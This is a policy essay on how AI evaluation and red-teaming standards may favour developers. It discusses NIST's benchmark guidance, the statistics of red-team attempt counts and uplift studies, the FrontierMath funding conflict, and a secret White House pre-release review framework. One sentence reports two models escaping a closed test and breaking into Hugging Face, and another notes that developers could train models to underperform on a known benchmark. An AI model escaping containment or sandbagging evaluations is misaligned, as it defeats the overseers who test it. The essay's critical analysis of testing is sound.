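Strict rules do not always serve the public, because they can favour large companies. If people have to read each answer, and each takes two minutes, checking 2,000 attempts takes about 67 hours for a single type of harm. A large company could easily afford this, but a start-up might give up.

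The choice of which version of a model to test can also favour one kind of company over another. Many developers add safeguards to a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions. If testers leave the filter on, a company that runs the model on its own servers gets credit for it, which is fair because customers cannot remove it. A developer that offers its model for download would get the same credit, although any user could delete the filter. But if testers switch all filters off, the company that runs its own servers gets no credit for protection that is in place when customers use its model.

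### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the chatbot explains how to make the gas on 0.2% of attempts, or one in 500, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It passes if testers see no failures. Call the failure rate p, so that the chance of one harmless answer is 1 − p, or 0.998. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is 0.998 multiplied by itself n times. The testers therefore see at least one failure with probability

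1 − (1 − p)^n

For 100 attempts, 0.998^100 is about 0.82, so the testers have only an 18% chance of finding a failure.

| Attempts required | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 1,500 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

This chatbot would pass a test of 100 attempts more than four times out of five, but it would almost always fail the one with 2,000. Even a chatbot that failed on 3% of attempts would pass the 100-attempt test about one time in twenty. Yet 100 attempts sounds thorough, and a committee member could propose it simply to save money.

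The number of attempts means little unless the standard also defines an attempt. If a chatbot always fails on one question in 500 and never on the others, testers who ask 2,000 different questions, drawn at random, have a 98% chance of finding a failure. Testers who draw 20 questions and ask each one 100 times also make 2,000 attempts, but their chance is about 4%, because they learn nothing new by repeating a safe question.

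Other clauses in a standard can also weaken a strict requirement on the number of attempts. If the program that marks the answers misses half of the failures, a test of 2,000 attempts catches the original chatbot 86% of the time. If the pass mark allows failures on up to 0.5% of attempts, the chatbot can fail ten times in 2,000 and still pass, and it would pass more than 99% of the time.

The formula fits automated tests better than red-teaming by people. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts the next question, so the attempts are not independent and the chance of success may rise with each one. A hundred attempts by an expert could be more informative than thousands by a program. A red-teaming standard might therefore have to specify the testers' skill and hours, which are harder to check than the number of attempts.

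### What NIST and the international network have settled

On 30 January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, its voluntary draft guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The draft covers benchmarks that a program can run and score by itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

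In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued a best-practice document for outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first. The document builds on the American draft, AI 800-2, and NIST had already said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. A gap in the American draft can therefore reappear in the international text.

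The firmest recommendations in both texts are about record-keeping. The network wants testers to record the model's version, the company that served it, all relevant settings, and whether the safeguards were on or off and why. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST wants evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result, to report the uncertainty in their scores, and not to claim more than the test supports.

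Neither text fixes the number of runs. The network advises running each question several times, balancing the number against the budget and recording the choice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says NIST's draft treats the number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asks for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, and found that the same AI agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. An average score hides this inconsistency. An agent that always fails the same three tasks in ten gets the same score as one that fails a different three each time, but the first agent's owner can avoid using it for those three tasks.

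Another AI model often marks the answers and decides what counts as a failure. The network tells testers to compare this model's marks with human judgements on a "representative sample", but gives no sample size or minimum level of agreement. It also warns that automated marking can push testers towards things that a machine can score easily.

NIST's draft concentrates on what models can do, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups objected in the National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried the draft on language models that recommend homes, testing for racial steering, which sends buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start,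 when evaluators define what to measure. An evaluator could follow the rest of the guidance perfectly and never look for discrimination. The groups want NIST to explicitly include a check for discrimination in uses such as housing, lending and employment.

There is also no pass mark. The network's document does not cover how to interpret results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small group that works on AI safety credentials, points out that NIST's draft does not discuss using results for certification or say when to retest an updated model. A developer could test a model under the guidance in March, update it in April and keep quoting the March score.

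The network advises testers to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find a badly configured model, but it could favour developers by accident. A tester who gets a lower score than the developer will look for a mistake, but may not look if the scores match, even if both made the same error. The tester could correct for this by also checking some of the results that match.

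NIST lists publishing transcripts, the full records of what a model did in each test, as an emerging practice. The network tells testers to keep such records, which is weaker because outsiders cannot check unpublished records.

NIST has since gone further towards flexibility. In August it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. The framework helps organisations build their own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) processes instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Such tailoring is useful to a hospital with unusual needs, but a developer that designs its own test makes most of the seven decisions itself.

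### Measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026 NIST opened another draft, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. "SI" apparently stands for superintelligence. Uplift is how much AI increases people's ability to do something, compared with what they could do without it, for example with an internet search. NIST's draft covers uplift studies, which the International Network left out of its July document.

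In a typical uplift study, one group attempts a task with the AI model and another attempts it without. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. If it can use last year's chatbot, the new model will seem to add little, and a series of such studies could find only small increases while the total danger grew. The choice of participants also matters, because a model that helps beginners a lot may do nothing for experts.

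The size of the study can also decide the outcome. Suppose 20% of beginners succeed at a dangerous task with a search engine and 30% succeed with the model. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, they would probably find "no significant uplift", which a developer could cite as reassurance. If a standard lets the developer choose the comparison and the number of participants, the developer can largely determine the result. A stricter standard would at least require the developer to report the smallest increase the study could reliably have detected.

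### The ISO and IEC work on red-teaming

SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI, is writing a series of specifications for testing. The overview (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases the choice of tests on the risks of the system and its development. This is reasonable, but it gives considerable power to whoever lists the risks. If a developer's list omits poison gas, its testers have no reason to ask the system about it.

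The part on red-teaming, TS 42119-7, became a registered project in April 2025. ISO/IEC describe it as "technology-agnostic guidance" on identifying risks and ways of attacking a system, and on planning and carrying out the tests. It can give testers a common vocabulary and sequence of steps. But because it is meant for every kind of AI, from chatbots to medical scanners, it can hardly set one number of attempts for all of them, so whoever plans the test will probably still choose that number.

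Part 8, which Singapore proposed according to SmartCitiesWorld, could be more specific because it covers only systems that generate text from written prompts. The scope proposed by ISO/IEC includes requirements as well as guidance, and covers red-teaming, documentation and the interpretation of results. Part 8 could include a pass mark or a minimum level of effort, so a company worried about either would have most reason to send an editor to work on this part.

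### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group, created the FrontierMath benchmark to test AI models on very hard mathematics. Fortune (2025) reported that the benchmark contained only "new and unpublished" problems, so that they could not have been in models' training data. Models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%.

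OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement. One of Epoch's contractors then complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI also had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch kept back for independent testing.

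Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and promised to tell contributors more about funding and access in future. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But according to The Decoder, Glazer also said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which it was still developing. The economist Paul Romer wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

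Epoch had a fair reason to take the money. Hundreds of original research-level problems are expensive to produce, and it had approached several other possible funders. OpenAI has said that it did not use the problems to guide o3's development, and nobody has shown otherwise. But OpenAI had the most to gain from a high score, and it owned the questions, had most of the answers, ran the test and announced the result. A finished holdout set would have let Epoch check OpenAI's account. Without one, outsiders had to trust the company, as users of Dual_EC_DRBG had to trust the NSA.

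FrontierMath is a privately developed benchmark, so this was a conflict of interest rather than capture of a government standard. But a government standard can introduce the same problem if it directs evaluators to use established benchmarks. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private so that models cannot learn them. FrontierMath's were private from nearly everyone except OpenAI, so the advice needs to specify who may see them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one way to do this, a NIST programme launched in July 2026 that withholds its test data from the models before evaluation.

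### Immature science or favouritism

These texts may leave so much open because nobody yet knows what to put in them. Epoch AI ran one model on a science benchmark with different prompts and settings, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that difference could have been chance. A committee that set the pass mark at 77% would have passed or failed the same model largely by luck. For agents, Epoch found that the software around the model can change the score much more. Statisticians are also still improving the basic tools. In February 2026 NIST tested a method on results from 22 models, and it often measured the uncertainty in their scores more precisely than current techniques.

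Setting a numerical requirement too early can also do harm. Developers may train their models to pass the test in the standard and neglect everything else, and a number that suits this year's chatbots may be useless for next year's agents. If the committee then needs three years to revise it, a flexible text with good records would have served the public better.

I find this convincing for prompts, settings and the choice of software.

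The argument that more research is needed is less convincing for the number of attempts, because a simple, long-established formula gives that number once a committee decides how rare a failure it wants to catch and how sure it wants to be of catching it. The missing decision is how much risk the public should accept, and more research on benchmarks will not settle it. NIST could reasonably answer that AI 800-2 serves too many purposes for a single figure, but it could still ask every evaluator to state the failure rate that the test was likely to detect.

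Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish immature science from favouritism. If drafters were merely uncertain, the gaps in the text should sometimes hurt developers and sometimes help them, so a text that is vague only where precision would cost developers money is suspect. Developers' claims can also be compared with their own practice. If a company tells a committee that 2,000 attempts are impractical but runs 20,000 before each release, its objection does not reflect a limit of the science. It would help to know, too, whether the drafters tightened the text once researchers had settled a question, and who had asked them to remove a number or a harm from an earlier version.

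So far the texts point mostly to immature science. The network tells testers to try to draw out a model's full ability, which is unwelcome to a developer that wants a dangerous skill to look weak. It also gives figures where its members have experience, suggesting as a rule of thumb that testers keep 20–30% of the questions unseen until the final run. Even the thin treatment of discrimination has an innocent explanation, since NFHA and its co-signers say the field has not yet turned many human rights concerns into things a benchmark can measure. But the comments CAISI received on AI 800-2 could show who asked for what, and CAISI does not plan to publish them.

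## Openness: who is consulted on US government testing of AI models

Anyone could at least read and respond to the draft of AI 800-2. A few months later, the White House wrote rules for reviewing the most powerful AI models before release and showed them only to companies it had invited. Several of the same companies and agencies take part in both NIST's fairly open testing work and the closed testing work run from the White House.

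### NIST's consortium

NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The consortium still works on measurement, but it now also aims to speed up the adoption of AI and promote American AI technology.

Any organisation with relevant technical skills can send a letter of interest, and NIST admits applicants with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under a CRADA, the laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but not money, and it may keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

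First-come admission stops officials from picking favourites, but it does not produce a balanced membership. NIST's announcement reserves no places for consumer groups and does not limit the share held by companies. A large developer's lawyers can approve a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) quickly, while a tenants' association may need months and may not count as technically capable. Existing members must sign an amendment accepting the changes to stay, so an organisation that joined to work on safety and objects to promoting American products would have to leave.

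Six task groups do the work:

- *Testing, evaluation, verification and validation* writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that go to private standard-setting bodies.
- *Annotation for AI risks and validity* develops tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- *Evaluation and measurement methods* identifies gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- *BENGAL* works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.
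- *Documentation cards* writes templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- *Chemical and biological security*, which NIST is restarting, shares ways of evaluating AI in those fields.

Members probably have the most influence in the group that writes zero drafts, because whoever supplies the first text has an advantage, as Shrishak said of JTC 21. Outsiders can see at least the start of this work: NIST (2026) reported in March, in slides for its Visiting Committee, that it had released outlines of two zero drafts for public comment.

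### CAISI's agreements with developers

The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

According to NIST, these agreements give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. Developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI shares its results with the developers in confidence, which helps them fix problems, but the public cannot tell what CAISI found or whether the developers acted on it.

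CAISI has separate agreements with research organisations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements can give it access to private benchmarks and company data. It also chairs a taskforce on national security testing, whose members include the NSA and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War.

Everyone else takes part mainly through public comment. CAISI received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents, and it took comments on AI 800-2 for two months. Other consultation is less open. For its planned standards on the security of AI data centres, NIST listed a workshop for industry and "listening sessions with AI companies, think tanks, etc." The advisory committee regulations exempt listening sessions.

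CAISI's priorities also include spreading AI through the US economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. This gives it some reason to prefer favorable results for American models. No public evidence shows that this incentive has changed a test, but confidential results make that hard to check.

NIST still used the abbreviation CAISI in March 2026, but by November some of its pages spelled it "CAISSI". The last two letters may stand for "superintelligence", as they apparently do in the title of NIST's November draft on uplift, but the spelling is the only evidence for that.

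### The 2023 letter about research partners

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the agency's plans to fund outside research through the new AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the money, and warned that AI safety research often cited itself and lacked proper expert review. Politico reported that RAND was one of the intended partners.

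The committee was worried about researchers rather than companies. A small group of like-minded specialists could persuade an agency to adopt its view of which risks matter. This is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. But few people had studied the dangers of advanced AI closely in 2023, and an agency in a hurry would naturally turn to the few who had.

NIST's open invitation to join the consortium addresses part of the complaint. Members are also not competing for grants, since CRADAs provide no federal money. But the invitation does not cover CAISI's other partnerships. NIST's March slides list RAND among CAISI's partners but do not explain how CAISI chose those partners.

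### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The closed side began with concern that AI models could be used for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. President Trump planned to sign an order on such models in May, but The Next Web reported that he cancelled the ceremony on the 21st over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

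Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a non-profit's court filing, distinguishes the order's classified part from its unclassified part. Section 3(a) creates a process for deciding whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its hacking ability. Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before release. Certain "trusted partners" also get the model early. The order does not classify this framework.

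With early access to a new model, a hospital or bank can find security holes in its own systems and repair them before criminals get the same model. The unsigned May draft, which Gizmodo published, mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive such help.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The NSA has the expertise for this, but it also has a stake in the decision, because a model that finds unknown flaws would help it break into foreign computer systems. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders cannot check the agency's judgment. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has used a review to help its own hacking.

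### Who saw the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

Officials went through the text with industry at the White House the next day, but accounts of who attended differ. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies were there. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally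 left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. These accounts may describe different meetings, since officials seem to have held more than one that day.

It is also unclear whether the companies could still change the framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) described it as a draft for review, while the White House official had called it complete. The government has since identified the framework as a document dated 31 July, before the 4 August meetings. Either the companies changed nothing at those meetings, or the government has not disclosed a later version.

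### What leaked

People briefed on the meetings described the main rules to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions;
- developers should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will release;
- during the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it;
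- the developer's own employees have limited access to it in that period;
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The limit on employees matters because developers often use new models internally for weeks before customers get them. A review that covers only the public release would miss anything that goes wrong in those weeks. But restricting a company's engineers for a month hurts the company considerably, and would hurt it more if rivals outside the framework kept working.

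Three people familiar with the policy confirmed that it exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and alter the model. Axios reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

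The exemption for open models seems odd on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open one, so a check before release would seem more useful for open models. The best argument for the exemption is that the strongest open models are Chinese and a voluntary American scheme cannot reach their developers, so including open models would have burdened only their American competitors.

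Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models. Its staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met the president and two cabinet secretaries the week before (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). This shows that the company had access, but nobody has reported that Huang asked for the exemption. Not all open developers agree that the exemption helps them. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Officials told companies at the meetings that the testing might include open models later.

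### The coalition letter and the records lawsuit

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They included progressive groups, such as Public Citizen, and conservative and free-market groups, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold "some portions", but the signatories wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and strengthen those companies' market position.

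On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved, and on 1 September it sued them under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies help find and fix software flaws. It argued in its motion that state legislators, investors and independent evaluators were making decisions under federal rules they could not see.

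The government responded quickly but disclosed very little. In mid-September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October, the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

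The refusal came with an index that describes each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
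| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November, and the White House had still not published the framework.

The index shows that as early as 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials told companies which trusted partners they had cleared. The government was therefore deciding who got early access before it had finished the rules for those decisions. According to the index, officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If so, the developers supplied the names from which officials chose, and an organisation that was not already a customer may have had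 little chance of selection.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little in public. Sources told Mitchell that the reasons were national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. The White House official who spoke to Axios in August said the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

The case for a secret benchmark is strong. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review, or remove the tested skills while leaving similar ones in place. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a published threshold roughly which abilities the United States considers dangerous and how well it can detect them. Secrecy would require trusting the NSA, but a small group of outside experts with security clearances could check the benchmark without publishing it.

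A defender of the secret framework could first point to the danger of theft. A stolen copy of an unreleased hacking model would be extremely valuable, and the framework apparently covers where such models are stored and who can access them. Thieves could use a published list of trusted partners to choose whom to attack. The danger was real in August 2026, when OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

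Officials also had little time, because the order gave them 60 days and a single round of public comment can take that long. If they expect to rewrite a document every few months, they may also fear that publishing would commit them to each early version. Finally, if the scheme really is voluntary, it resembles the confidential testing agreements that CAISI already has with developers.

These are good reasons to withhold some of the framework, but not all seven pages. A thief learns nothing useful from how long a review takes, which office runs it or how a developer can challenge a decision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could publish an evolving document with a date and version number, as NIST does with its drafts.

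The legal grounds also seem inconsistent with what officials said earlier. The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers only properly classified information, yet in August the White House official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

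Showing the text to companies may also have weakened the claim of privilege. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged between the department and Indian tribes as internal government documents, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI companies were surely doing the same. But the government also relies on the privilege for presidential communications, which raises different questions. A court could also accept the national security claim without ruling on the others.

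### Is the scheme a licence in practice?

The framework is not a licence in the sense of permission that a company must have before it can lawfully act. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An expert quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism".

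Critics reply that companies have seen the government act against a release it objected to. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export control law. Anthropic suspended access worldwide to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

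The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together make the programme "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

The claim describes June and July well. The government stopped one company's models, and another company waited for approval before a full launch. The claim less clearly describes the framework, which officials completed afterwards, possibly to replace sudden orders with a predictable procedure. No company is known to have refused a review under the framework and then suffered for it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another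 administration might have done the same.

Secrecy makes the critics' claim more plausible, though. If the criteria were published, a company could point out that officials had held up its model for a reason outside them, or had let a rival's similar model through. While the criteria stay secret, a company's safest course is to do whatever officials ask. Companies may therefore not feel free to decline, which also weakens the argument that a voluntary scheme needs less openness.

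The same problem affects trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. Nobody has reported this happening, but the public would have no way to find out if it did.

### The two routes compared

| | NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2 | The framework under Executive Order 14409 |
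|---|---|---|
| Access to drafts | Anyone could read the draft | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft; other invited companies saw the text in August |
| Published reasons | The draft explains its recommendations, but CAISI does not plan to publish the comments | None for the rules themselves; a few brief explanations of the secrecy |
| Chance to object | Two months of written comments | Private conversations for invited companies; open letters and lawsuits for others |

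The comparison somewhat favours NIST, because AI 800-2 is voluntary advice on testing and contains no secrets. CAISI's testing agreements are more like the framework, and the public knows little about the results of those tests either. The main difference is that the framework combines secrecy with more power. CAISI tests models and advises developers under its agreements, while officials under the framework also decide which models qualify for review and which organisations get them before everyone else.

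The two routes also overlap. The NSA chooses the covered models under the order and belongs to CAISI's taskforce. Hammond counts NIST among the agencies that carry out the framework. The large developers that discussed the White House's text in private also have testing agreements with CAISI and can respond to its drafts like anyone else. A small open-source developer can join NIST's consortium and comment on AI 800-2, but it cannot read the rules that may affect its market most.

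### What companies changed

The framework's three earliest known readers outside government were companies it would cover. No public record shows what they asked for or whether they got it.

According to The Portland Medium, some AI companies wanted a review of about 14 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the order with the White House. The Next Web described an earlier draft with a mandatory 90-day review, whereas the signed order has a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The text therefore moved much closer to the companies' position, although they did not get everything they wanted. But the president gave his own reason for rejecting the earlier draft, and a shorter review may be long enough. The accounts also conflict, since The Portland Medium described a draft in which the review was already voluntary.

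This evidence is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The first part can be met, because the order's public purpose is to keep dangerous hacking tools away from attackers without holding back useful AI. The second requires a critic to compare the draft the three companies saw with the 31 July version and show that the changes harmed the public. The third requires seeing the companies' comments. It is equally possible that the companies asked for stricter security or clearer definitions and officials refused.

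Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy might not settle this. Its narrowed request covers the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, but not the earlier draft or the feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies could publish their own comments, unless they have promised the government not to.

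## Procedural safeguards proposed for AI evaluation and red-teaming standards

A body that writes standards for AI evaluation or red-teaming could avoid the secrecy of the White House framework by keeping and publishing every draft and comment from its first meeting onward. Reformers have proposed many other safeguards, though few wrote specifically about testing standards. Most wrote about European product standards or the auditing of AI companies, and one group wrote about climate standards.

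### Who sits on the committee

A seat limit caps the share of a committee that any one kind of member can hold. The American National Standards Institute has traditionally allowed no category more than a third of the seats on committees writing safety standards, or a majority on committees writing other standards. Such a cap stops developers from outvoting everyone else, but its effect depends heavily on how the body sorts members into categories, as the argument over JTC 21's consultants showed. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that write climate standards for companies, calls for each category to be precisely defined and for industry to have no part in choosing the non-industry members.

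A developer can get around a cap on seats by sending employees through several national delegations, or by paying a consultant who counts as independent. To prevent this, the standards body would have to count participants by employer and require consultants to name their clients. Even then, a developer with one seat could write most of the draft standard.

Public lists of participants, funding and meetings make that kind of influence easier to see. The open letter's signatories ask standards bodies to disclose their funders, the amounts received and any conditions attached. An AI committee should also list each member's employer and relevant clients, and every meeting about the text, including private calls. With this list, campaigners would have known about the Election Assistance Commission's calls with manufacturers in time to object. Companies can still pass money through a trade association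 or agree on a position informally. Some members may need anonymity, such as those who test whether models help with biological weapons. The body could publish their employers without their names.

Disclosure does nothing for groups that cannot afford to come. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), researchers interviewed members of JTC 21's working groups and civil society organisations. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers to civil society's involvement. The institute suggested three ways for the EU to help:

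- widen the legal category of organisations that receive EU money and must be allowed to take part;
- give more civil society experts StandICT grants, which pay individuals to work on standards, including in national delegations;
- fund a central hub to support participation, building on what trade unions and consumer groups already do.

A hub might let a specialist in disability law advise on one clause without following the committee for years. Small firms need similar help, mainly because taking part uses an engineer's working time. Whoever awards the grants can favour agreeable participants, and a company could set up a friendly group that qualifies for one. An agency outside the committee could reduce both risks by awarding the grants itself, publishing its criteria and requiring applicants to name their other funders.

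### Drafts, comments and numbers

Publishing a draft achieves little if the committee can ignore the comments. The open letter's signatories want standards bodies to show how they handled input at every stage and explain why they rejected any of it. NIST made a similar promise for its cryptographic standards after the 2014 review, but CAISI does not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2.

A committee that promises to answer comments can technically keep that promise by replying "noted", or by changing the text after the comment period, as the Election Assistance Commission did. For binding federal rules, US courts require the final text to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that makes a surprising change has to ask for comments again. A body that writes voluntary standards could adopt the same rule. It also needs a way to handle large numbers of comments, because a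 company can now use a language model to produce a hundred long ones in an afternoon. The body could answer each distinct argument once, however many comments repeat it.

The next safeguard would require drafters to record, as they write the standard, who proposed each number, definition and list of harms, on what evidence, and what a test that used it would miss. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly argues that oversight of AI companies begins too late without contemporaneous records.

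*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions their model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers ask, so it can answer one in twenty and still pass. That failure rate may be sensible for rude jokes but far too lax for poison gas, and readers can judge it only if the drafters explain why they chose it.

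Drafters can evade the requirement to explain thresholds by citing "industry practice" or by leaving the number out. For example, a clause that requires "an appropriate number of attempts" has no threshold to explain. The standards body should therefore also require drafters to give a reason for leaving a number out.

### Who can reject a proposal

In an independent technical review, people with no stake in the result check whether a clause does what its drafters intended. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) raised this idea in a letter to President Trump in May, before he signed Executive Order 14409. The group thought his reported plan to consult experts from leading AI companies was sensible, but asked him to add academics and independent research organisations. A standard-setting body can weaken a review by choosing friendly reviewers or asking them a narrow question, so it should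 publish both the question and the answer.

Reviewers also need somebody to act on their findings, so government staff must be able to reject advice, as the 2014 review of NIST insisted. But staff can have conflicts of interest too. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that reviewers step aside if their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company whose model they are reviewing. Otherwise, an agency could use a technical review to punish a company.

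An appeal gives the losing side another chance, before people who did not write the text. The appeals that Circular A-119 describes cover only procedure. There is a good case for letting appeals over testing standards also cover demonstrable technical mistakes, such as a wrong calculation. A small panel might have settled a dispute like Bernstein's complaint about Kyber-512 in a few weeks. The panel could send a clause back to the committee rather than rewrite it. A rich company might appeal against every clause to delay the standard, so the panel would need a deadline, and the existing text should stay in force while the panel decides.

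### Review dates and withdrawal triggers

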